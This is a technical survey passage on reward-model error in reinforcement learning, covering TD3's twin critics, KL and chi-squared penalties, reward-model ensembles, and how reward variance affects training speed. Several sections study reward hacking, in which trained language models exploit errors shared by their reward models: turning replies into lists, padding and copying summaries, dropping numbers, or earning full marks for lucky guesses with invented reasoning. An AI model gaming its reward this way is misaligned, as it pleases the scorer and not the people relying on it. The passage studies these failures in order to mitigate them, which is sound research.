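Picking the action with the highest estimated value produces overestimates even when a critic's errors average zero. Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and the critic's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of the two estimates is 0.56 on average. With ten such actions, the highest estimate is 1.54 on average.

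A value network then spreads the error, because it trains on its own predictions. When an action $a$ in state $s$ earns a reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, the network's target for $Q(s,a)$ is

$$y = r+\gamma\,Q(s',a'),$$

where $a'$ is the policy's next action and $\gamma$ is the discount. An overestimate at $s'$ therefore raises the estimate at $s$, and later the estimates at the states before it. If every step adds an error of 0.1 and $\gamma=0.99$, the total error approaches $0.1\,(1+0.99+0.99^2+\cdots)=10$.

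In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) showed that critics also overestimate values when policies are trained by pathwise derivatives, which don't involve comparing a list of actions. A small step along the critic's slope raises the critic's estimate at least as much as an equally long step along the true slope, but raises the true value no more than that step would. So unless the critic underestimates the value of the policy produced by the true slope, it overestimates the value of the policy produced by its own. In tests of DDPG, a standard pathwise method, on a simulated hopper and a two-legged walker, the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the returns from 1,000 episodes.

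Their method, TD3, trains two value networks on the same target:

$$y=r+\gamma\,\min_{i=1,2}Q_i\big(s',\,\pi(s')+\varepsilon\big).$$

Taking the minimum of the two critics' estimates can make the result too low. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this error to overestimation because the policy avoids actions with low estimates, so the error doesn't spread. They had also tried having each critic evaluate the policy trained on the other. This reduced the overestimates but didn't remove them, because both critics learned from the same stored experience and from each other's predictions.

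The noise $\varepsilon$ averages the critic over nearby actions. It has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the algorithm clips it to between −0.5 and 0.5. If the critic has a false spike 10 units high but only 0.01 wide at the chosen action, the noisy action falls within it about 2% of the time, so the spike adds about 0.2 to the target on average instead of 10.

TD3 also updates the policy only once for every two critic updates. In a test on the hopper task, value estimates for a fixed policy converged even when the critic's targets changed quickly. When the policy was also learning, fast-changing targets made the estimates diverge. Bad estimates make the policy worse, and a worse policy leads to worse estimates, so it helps to let the estimates settle before updating the policy.

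The table gives the average return at the end of training for the full method and for versions with one part removed, over ten runs of a million steps each.

| Task | TD3 | Without the minimum | Without action noise | Without the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 8,988 | 9,591 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 2,393 | 2,407 |
| Walker | 4,565 | 2,579 | 4,034 | 4,696 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 4,155 | 3,754 |

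Taking the minimum of TD3's two critic estimates mattered most on three of the four tasks, but it slightly lowered the return on the half-cheetah. The thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds its methods on TD3.

Of TD3's techniques, only taking the minimum across critics carried over directly to reward models for text. A designer can't add a little Gaussian noise to a word, and a frozen reward model doesn't change, so there is no reason to delay policy updates until it settles. The minimum is also used differently. TD3 uses it to train the critics, and the policy is updated using the gradient of the first critic alone, whereas in reward modelling the lowest score is itself the policy's reward.

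### The policy that a KL penalty produces

Language-model trainers first relied on a different safeguard, the KL penalty. For one prompt, with starting policy $\rho$, trained policy $\pi$ and reward model $r$, the penalised objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}.$$

Its best policy has an exact formula. Define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y}\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

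Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\rho(y)}+\beta\log Z$, and substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The last term is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. A very large $\beta$ keeps the policy at its starting point, and a $\beta$ near zero puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answers.

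Every extra point of score multiplies an answer's probability, relative to the others, by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$. Even then, an answer with a starting probability of one in a trillion would have to score 2.8 points above all the rest to get half of the final probability. The penalty therefore guards against moderate errors on outputs that the starting policy almost never produces, which are also the outputs that annotators are least likely to have compared. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the penalty helps to stabilise training when the reward model is noisy.

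The drift penalty does little about the critic's errors on common answers. In the four-answer example from the first section, the critic scored the worst answer, A, as high as the best, D, so the policy stays exactly four times as likely to give A as D at every value of $\beta$. With $\beta=0.2$, the optimal policy's true reward is 0.22, compared with 0.28 before training.

### A rare error that costs almost nothing

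A large enough error defeats the penalty even on very rare outputs. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain meaningless string with probability $10^{-12}$, and the reward model wrongly scores it at a million while everything else scores about 0. A new policy produces the string with probability 0.001 and otherwise behaves as before. Its KL divergence from the start is

$$0.001\log\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}+0.999\log 0.999\approx 0.0207-0.0010\approx 0.02 \text{ nats},$$

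and its expected proxy reward is higher by $0.001\times10^6=1{,}000$. The true reward has hardly changed, because 999 replies in 1,000 are as good as before. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy would go much further and produce the string almost every time, since the penalty for that is only 2.8.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version for heavy-tailed rewards. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential (formally, $e^{tx}\,P(X>x)\to\infty$ for every $t>0$). If the proxy reward of the starting policy's outputs has a finite mean and a heavy tail, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon>0$ there is a policy with an average proxy reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the starting policy below $\epsilon$.

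The proof builds the policy by picking a threshold $t$ and raising the total probability of outputs that score above it to $c/t$. Each of them scores more than $t$, so together they add about $c$ or more to the average. The KL cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P(X>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than the threshold $t$, so the bound shrinks to zero as $t$ rises. If $P(X>t)=t^{-2}$ and $c=1{,}000$, the bound is 0.028 nats at $t=10^6$ and 0.00004 nats at $t=10^9$.

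If the proxy reward has light tails, a policy cannot raise it enormously while keeping a tiny KL divergence from the starting policy. For example, if the scores have a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, no policy within 0.02 nats of the start can raise the average by more than 0.2. This limit also applies to the true reward when its tail is light. In that case, any policy with an enormous proxy reward and a tiny KL divergence has about the same true reward as at the start.

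The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect ordinary training with a fixed penalty to raise both the reward and the KL divergence. Policy-gradient training also uses only sampled outputs, which would almost never include a string with probability $10^{-12}$. Kwa and colleagues consider the failure more likely when trainers hold the KL divergence at a target value, because the policy can then gain more proxy reward from a rare, extreme error than from better answers.

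When the reward model's error $X$ is light-tailed and independent of the true reward $V$, the factor $e^{(V+X)/\beta}$ splits into $e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. As long as the sums are finite, the optimal policy then has the same distribution of true reward as if it had been trained on $V$ alone. But independence is a strong assumption, and it isn't enough for the error to average zero at every level of true reward. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, $V$ has a standard normal distribution and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large errors, so selecting for them never raises the average true reward much above 1.

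### The tails of two reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

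Samples of this size can't reveal an error with a probability of $10^{-12}$, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with an algorithm designed for adversarial attacks. The best sequence scored only about 2.6 above the average Llama reply, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would add 0.026 to the expected reward and require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, whereas the error in the example above gives a large reward for little divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences, so worse ones could exist.

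If the tails are light, they can't explain the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured with a gold model. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are dependent, so that features that mistakenly raise a reward model's score also make a reply worse.

A simple precaution is to bound the reward. With scores capped at 10, the meaningless string would add 0.01 to the expected reward instead of 1,000. But the cap does harm if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. If a trading program's gains and losses count only up to a limit, it gets no extra reward for a huge gain and no extra penalty for a ruinous loss.

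### Charging for the size of the ratio

A different penalty makes the rare string expensive. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose the chi-squared divergence,

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)=\frac12\sum_y\rho(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}-1\right)^2.$$

The KL divergence depends on the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\rho$, while the chi-squared divergence depends on the square of that ratio. Raising the string's probability from $10^{-12}$ to 0.001 multiplies it by a billion, so the chi-squared divergence is about 500,000, compared with 0.02 nats of KL. With a coefficient of 0.1, the best policy under the chi-squared penalty still exploits the error, but it produces the string only about once in 100,000 replies, a hundred times less often than in the example, whereas the best policy under the KL penalty uses the string for almost every reply.

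The square is there for a reason. A reward model trained on the starting policy's outputs is accurate on those outputs, and designers want to know how much of that accuracy survives when the policy changes. Let $e(y)$ be the reward model's error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|=\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[\frac{\pi}{\rho}\,|e|\Big]\le\sqrt{1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\rho}[e^2]}.$$

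In the example, the root-mean-square error over the starting policy's outputs is $\sqrt{10^{-12}\times10^{12}}=1$. The bound for the new policy is therefore about 1,000, equal to its average error. The KL divergence is only 0.02, which does not indicate an error this large.

Huang and colleagues show that combining the two penalties stops any answer's probability from growing by more than a factor of about $1+R/\beta$, where $R$ is the range of the true reward. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is about $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limits are about 11 and 22,000. Their algorithm is a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to ranked pairs without training a separate reward model. DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\rho)$, and the new version uses $\beta(\pi/\rho+\log(\pi/\rho))$ instead.

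They illustrate the difference with four answers. A safe answer has a starting probability of ½ and a reward of ½. Two rare answers have a probability of $1/(2n)$ each, and one is excellent, with a reward of 1, while the other has a reward of 0. The fourth answer has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. With $n=100$ comparisons, there is a 13% chance that the data include neither rare answer, and the fitted reward model may then swap their rewards. If it does, the KL-penalised policy at $\beta=0.1$ has a true reward of 0.20, which is worse than the 0.255 it started with, while the combined penalty gives 0.47. Choosing the best $\beta$ for each penalty narrows the gap, with 0.42 for the KL penalty and 0.48 for the combined one.

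The drawback is that the combined penalty is as large for a rare good answer as for a rare bad one. In this example it brings the policy close to the safe answer's 0.5, but the policy can't learn to give the excellent answer until someone compares that answer with another. The theoretical guarantee also assumes that the policies under consideration include the best one under the combined penalty.

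### Combining several reward models

Both penalties depend only on how far the policy has moved, so they restrain it equally whether the reward model is right or wrong. An ensemble, or group of critics, offers a way to tell these cases apart, because when separately trained reward models disagree about a reply, at least one of them must be wrong.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$:

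$$\bar r=\frac1k\sum_i r_i,\qquad \min_i r_i,\qquad \bar r-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

They are the mean, the worst case, and the mean minus $\lambda$ times the variance. The table shows each of them for three invented replies, with five reward models and $\lambda=0.5$.

| Reply | The five scores | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus variance term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
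| Bad answer that one model overrates | 3.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 1.10 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 3.0, 2.9, 3.1, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.00 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

One faulty model is enough to make the mean rank the first bad answer above the sound one. The other two rules rank these two answers correctly, but none of the three rules helps with the second bad answer.

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. They also ran a version in which they deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human annotators often disagree. Each ensemble had five reward models, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same data. The models differed only in the random starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

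With best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n=12{,}500$ and reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. The worst-case and variance rules showed no overoptimisation, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Under PPO, these two rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it. Adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold score. The ensembles still helped when the reward models were almost as large as the policy.

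### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using comparisons labelled by people. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model would make similar mistakes, so they pretrained a T5 language model from scratch with five random seeds at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each one five times for each task. From the resulting 25 reward models per task and size, they formed ensembles of five whose members differed either in pretraining or only in fine-tuning.

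The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a model's scores for a prompt, so a minimum or median across models is meaningless unless that constant is fixed. If one model scores two replies 2 and 1 and another scores them 12 and 13, the minimum always comes from the first model, so the second has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore first added a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls every model's scores towards zero.

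The 25 reward models for each task were nearly equally accurate on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less. Yet two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue. Held-out accuracy therefore did not show how differently the models would influence a policy.

The researchers used the largest reward models to pick the best of several candidate summaries of Reddit posts. A bigger reward model then compared the chosen summaries with ordinary outputs of the starting policy. Summaries chosen by the mean score of ensembles with different pretraining won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with different fine-tuning and 85.3% for single reward models. The bigger model was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging, so it may have shared some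 of their errors. Judgments by PaLM 2, a separate language model, also favoured the ensembles but showed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

The policies still found errors that all the reward models had in common:

- In dialogue, about 50% of replies became lists, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the training data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post.
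- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

A simple model shows why adding members can't fix this. Suppose each reward model's error is a shared part with variance $s^2$ plus an independent part with variance $v^2$. The average of $k$ models then has an error variance of

$$s^2+\frac{v^2}{k}.$$

If the shared and independent error variances are both 0.5, averaging five models cuts the total from 1 to 0.6, and averaging infinitely many cuts it only to 0.5. Disagreement between members reflects only the independent error, so subtracting a variance term does not correct the shared error either. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that this disagreement tends to be useful for borderline cases but understates uncertainty far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

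This may also explain the difference between the two studies. The mislabelled comparisons in Coste and colleagues' experiment followed no pattern, whereas people's choices do. In the Reddit data, preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones. Every reward model could learn this pattern, and training exaggerated it. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, PPO needed a small KL penalty in addition to the ensemble, which also suggests that the ensemble members had some errors in common.

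### Cheaper committees and weight averaging

Running five reward models on every reply takes five times as much compute as running one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) instead gave a single network three output layers, each producing its own score. In a gold-model test with a 1.3-billion-parameter network, this design reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models, and both avoided the decline seen with a single reward model. But the three scores come from the same internal features, so by Eisenstein and colleagues' reasoning they should share even more errors than separately fine-tuned models do.

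Weight averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, reduce the cost further. Designers fine-tune several reward models from the same pretrained network, average their parameters, and use the resulting single network:

$$r_{\text{WARM}}(x,y)=r\Big(x,y;\;\frac1k\sum_i\theta_i\Big).$$

When the fine-tuned parameters $\theta_i$ lie close together, the score changes almost linearly between them, so the averaged network gives roughly the mean of the individual scores. The common starting point matters because two networks can compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, and averaging their parameters would then mix units that do different things. But a common starting point also rules out the varied pretraining that made Eisenstein and colleagues' best ensembles work. The averaged network also gives no measure of disagreement, so designers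 can't use the lowest score or subtract the variance of the scores.

*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews these methods and reports that weight averaging makes reward models more reliable on unfamiliar outputs. It also cites a comparison of two kinds of low-compute ensemble, in which members with their own small sets of adjustable weights throughout the network resisted reward hacking better than members that differed only in the output layer. This fits the view that diversity is what matters. Reward models that route each input to a few specialised subnetworks are newer, but they generally need more computing resources to run.

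In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) extend the worry about shared errors to critics that change along with the policy during training. They argue that the critic and the policy can end up with the same blind spots instead of removing them.

Some recent training runs drop the KL penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero. Nothing in the objective then stops the policy from putting all its probability on the highest-scoring outputs, so only the size and number of updates limit how far it moves. Stopping training in time may work as well as the penalty, since the two had about the same effect on the true reward in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The risk also depends on the source of the reward. A program that checks the final answer to a mathematics problem avoids many errors of a learned reward model, but Wang and colleagues point out that it gives a lucky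 guess with invented reasoning the same score as a valid derivation.

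## Accurate reward models that teach slowly, 2023 to 2025

A KL penalty limits the harm from a reward model that scores bad outputs too highly, but it can't help when a reward model ranks outputs correctly and gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, as a perfect discriminator does with an image generator's outputs. In papers from 2023 and 2025, Noam Razin and his co-authors worked out when this happens to language models and how it slows their training.

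### Small differences, small gradients

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the policy gradient for a prompt is small whenever the scores of the policy's replies are close together. Let $V(x)$ be the average score of the replies to prompt $x$ and $\mathrm{STD}(x)$ their standard deviation. If scores lie between −1 and 1, then

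$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x)\| \le 6\,L\,J\;\mathrm{STD}(x)^{2/3}.$$

Here $L$ is the length of a reply in tokens, and $J$ is the largest factor by which a small change in the parameters can change the logits for the next token. If the standard deviation falls by a factor of 1,000, the bound falls by a factor of 100. The average score doesn't appear in the bound, so a policy whose replies are all equally bad gets as weak a signal as one whose replies are all excellent.

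The bound comes from the softmax function. The first section gave the gradient on one answer's logit as $p(y)\,(r(y)-\bar r)$. When the spread is small, a likely answer must score close to the average, so the second factor is small, and an answer with an unusual score must be rare, so the first factor is small. A language model has the same structure at every token, with the expected final score after that token in place of $r(y)$.

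Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate reference answers, doesn't have this problem. Suppose the only correct answer, $y$, has a probability of 0.001 and a score of 1, and every other answer scores −1. The policy gradient on the correct answer's logit is about 0.002. Supervised training raises $\log p(y)$, and its gradient on the same logit is $1-p(y)$, or 0.999. For a simplified linear model, Razin and colleagues prove that the time policy gradient takes to make the correct answer the most likely one grows at least as fast as $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, where STD is the starting standard deviation of the score, while supervised training takes time of order $\log(1/\mathrm{STD})$. Cutting STD from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first expression a hundred times larger but only doubles the second.

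PPO has the same weakness because its gradient has the same bound, plus a term for how far the policy has moved since the current round of updates began. That term is zero at the start of each round. Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt whose responses get nearly equal scores still contributes very little compared with the other prompts.

### Tasks on which PPO stalled

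To see how common the problem is, Razin and colleagues tested the small language models GPT-2 and T5-base on GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. They sampled ten outputs for each of 5,000 training inputs per dataset. In three of the datasets, the rewards for many inputs were low on average and barely varied. One of these was NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about a passage of text. The pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering, so nearly all its outputs earned the same low reward.

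PPO tended to change the average reward less for inputs whose rewards initially had a low standard deviation. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between an input's initial reward standard deviation and the change in its average reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised training. On ToTTo, where the model describes a table in one sentence, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.16.

A different explanation is that the model never sampled a good answer, so PPO had nothing to reinforce. The researchers tested this on classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the gradient exactly. They first trained a network to give each image several random labels, then rewarded a single label with 1 and all others with −1. When the rewarded label was not among those the network had first learned for the image, training with the exact gradient still failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable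 time. Poor sampling therefore can't be the only cause, since supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward on all inputs.

On NarrativeQA, PPO alone reached an average training reward of 0.101. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied outputs all gave lower rewards, between 0.011 and 0.080. A supervised phase before PPO raised the average to 0.537. A shorter supervised phase, with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual training steps, still led to 96% of the reward reached with the full phase. The supervised phase also greatly reduced the number of inputs whose outputs all received nearly equal rewards, which fits the theory. But these experiments used small models and no reward models trained on human preferences.

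### Accuracy and reward variance

Benchmarks for reward models mostly measure accuracy, the share of output pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, compare it with reward variance. Write $r_G$ for the true reward, $r$ for the reward model and $\mathcal D$ for a distribution over pairs of outputs. For a prompt $x$,

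$$\mathrm{acc}(r)=\Pr_{\{y,y'\}\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)=\operatorname{sign}\big(r_G(x,y)-r_G(x,y')\big)\Big],$$

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi}(r)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on the gaps between them. Dividing every score by 1,000 leaves accuracy unchanged and divides the variance by a million. The variance also depends on the policy $\pi$, because it counts only outputs that the policy is likely to produce. But benchmarks usually compute accuracy on a fixed set of outputs from other models.

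### Three theorems about training time

The theorems concern the time $t$ it takes for the average true reward on a prompt to rise by a chosen amount. They assume exact gradients and infinitely small steps, and they allow a KL penalty.

The first theorem applies to ordinary language-model policies. If $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, then

$$t\;\ge\;\frac{c}{L^2J^2}\cdot\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0}(r)\big]\Big)^{-1/3},$$

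where the average covers the training prompts and $c$ depends on the desired gain and the KL coefficient. The exponent comes from the 2023 bound, since $\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$ is the cube root of the variance and the parameters move at a speed equal to the gradient's length. A small gradient at the start isn't enough for the proof, because the gradient might grow rapidly once training is under way. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too when the variance is low, so the gradient can't grow quickly.

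In the four-answer example from the first section, the flat critic's reward variance was about 1,000 times lower than the true reward's, so the minimum time under this theorem is about 10 times longer. For policies with a separate logit for each answer, a sharper version that scales with the inverse of the standard deviation gives a factor of about 32, close to the example's initial slowdown of 31. The theorem describes how time scales but can't predict the length of a real training run. For replies of 512 tokens, its constant includes a division by about two million.

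The second theorem shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that is nearly always wrong. It assumes a tabular policy, in which every possible output has its own logit. For any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes $t$ as large as one likes, while another reward model, with an accuracy of at most $2/N$, keeps $t$ at most of order $1/\pi_0(y^+)$. Here $N$ is the number of possible outputs, and $y^+$ is an output good enough to provide the desired gain.

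The slow reward model ranks all outputs correctly but gives them scores that are close together. The fast one gives $y^+$ a score of 1 and all other outputs low scores in the wrong order, so it correctly ranks only the pairs that include $y^+$. With 1,000 outputs, that is 0.2% of all pairs. Proving that training is fast with this model requires tracking the policy over time to show that the probability of $y^+$ keeps growing and that no other output comes to dominate.

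In the four-answer example, the true order from worst to best is A, B, C, D. A critic that scores them 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 1 ranks only three of the six pairs correctly, but the true reward initially rises about 13 times faster than under the flat critic, which ranks all six correctly. This critic is also safe in the long run, because the answer it scores highest is the best one. Inaccurate reward models usually don't guarantee this. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so it doesn't imply that accuracy itself slows training.

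According to the third theorem, which also assumes a tabular policy, which of two reward models is better depends on the starting policy. Suppose a geometry problem has two good solutions, one by algebra and one by construction. One reward model gives 1 to the algebraic solution and −1 to everything else, and the other does the same for the construction. The variance of the first model's rewards is 0.64 for a policy that writes the algebraic solution 20% of the time, but only 0.000004 for a policy that writes it once in a million attempts, and training that second policy barely starts.

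In the formal statement, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two good outputs, and one group of policies satisfies

$$\pi_0(y_1)\ge c,\qquad \pi_0(y_2)\le \frac{1}{T^2}.$$

These policies achieve the gain in a time that doesn't depend on $T$ when trained with the reward model that favours $y_1$, but need a time at least proportional to $T$ with the one that favours $y_2$. For a second group, with $y_1$ and $y_2$ exchanged, the result reverses. Policies in both groups all start with the same average true reward, so the difference isn't due to one group being better at the task.

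### A perfect ranking with compressed scores

To test the theory with sampled gradients, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. They used ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the gold model. They used 80% of the prompts in UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions and replies, to train reward models and the other 20% to train the policy.

They trained five reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model. The models differed in the share of prompts whose replies came from the starting policy; the other prompts had UltraFeedback's original replies. A sixth reward model was the gold model with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts, so it ranked replies perfectly on every prompt, but its scores had almost no spread on that half.

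The researchers normalised each reward model's scores to an overall variance of 1 across 5,000 replies to 500 prompts. The reward variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the variation that comes from differences between replies to the same prompt.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy data | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
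| 75% on-policy data | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy data | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy data | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy data | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold model, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The policy was trained with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each reply's score with the average score of the other replies to the same prompt. These experiments used two replies per prompt. The compressed gold model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first couple of epochs, even the uncompressed gold model raised it more slowly than one of the trained reward models. About three quarters of the variation in the uncompressed gold model's scores was between prompts, and comparing replies to the same prompt cancels that part.

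The inaccurate reward models were ahead only temporarily. With longer training, the true reward of policies trained with them levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also typically reached a given true reward at a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy. Reward models that were accurate on UltraFeedback's replies but much less accurate on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

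Reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in proxy reward after one epoch. The correlation with the increase in true reward was 0.83, but it was much weaker when the researchers repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B, as the next table shows. The table's last row averages reward variance with accuracy on both kinds of reply.

| Correlation with the gain in true reward | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-1B | Pythia-1B, other supervised data | Pythia-1B, other gold model |
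|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Accuracy on the policy's replies | −0.28 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback replies | −0.51 | −0.07 | −0.51 | −0.18 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Each correlation rests on only six reward models. The researchers designed the compressed gold model as an extreme case, and its perfect accuracy and slow training help make the accuracy correlations negative. One epoch was also very early, since the software needed two epochs to go through all the prompts once. In the third column, the variances of the five trained reward models ranged only from 0.69 to 0.76, which left little difference to explain.

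There is fairly strong evidence that reward variance predicts how fast the proxy reward rises, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98 across the four set-ups, but only weak evidence that variance alone predicts the true reward. Variance includes a critic's errors as well as real differences in quality. In the four-answer example, the critic that wrongly gave A a score of 1 had a reward variance of 0.12, slightly above the true reward's 0.11, yet training on it lowered the true reward.

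### Four public reward models, six policies

Razin and colleagues tested the third theorem's prediction with four publicly available reward models. They trained six starting policies against each for two epochs, again using ArmoRM to measure the true reward. The first row of the table gives each reward model's score on RewardBench, an accuracy benchmark, and the other rows give the average gain over three runs.

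| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
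| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes with the policy. RM-Tulu-V2-8B was clearly the best for Llama-3.2-1B, although it scored 16 points below the leader on the benchmark. It gave the smallest gain for the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Some of the other differences, especially in the last row, are within the variation between runs.

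RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance and produced the largest increase in proxy reward for every policy. It never produced the largest increase in true reward, because it was the least accurate on the policies' own replies.

Neither accuracy nor reward variance predicted the results for Pythia-1B. GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B were both 70% accurate on its replies, and GRM-Gemma-2-2B had the lower reward variance (0.41 against 0.53), yet it led to a larger gain in true reward (0.176 against 0.148). The gap was wider (0.131 against 0.067) with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular method that also compares several replies to the same prompt. The theorems show that the best reward model can depend on the policy, but they don't provide a reliable way to pick it.

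### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying a flat reward model's scores by a constant widens their spread, but it also multiplies their random errors. In the four-answer example, a factor of 32 would give the flat critic about the same spread as the true reward, and with exact gradients the policy would then learn about equally fast from either. But an error twice as large as the gap between neighbouring answers' scores would still be twice as large as that gap after scaling.

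Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling rewards didn't change the trends. This is partly because the Adam optimiser cancels most of any factor that applies to the whole batch, so larger scores mainly make the KL penalty relatively weaker. They also normalised each reward model by its average spread within prompts, so that all had the same average reward variance. The original variances still correlated at 0.94 with the gain in proxy reward, but only at 0.28 with the gain in true reward.

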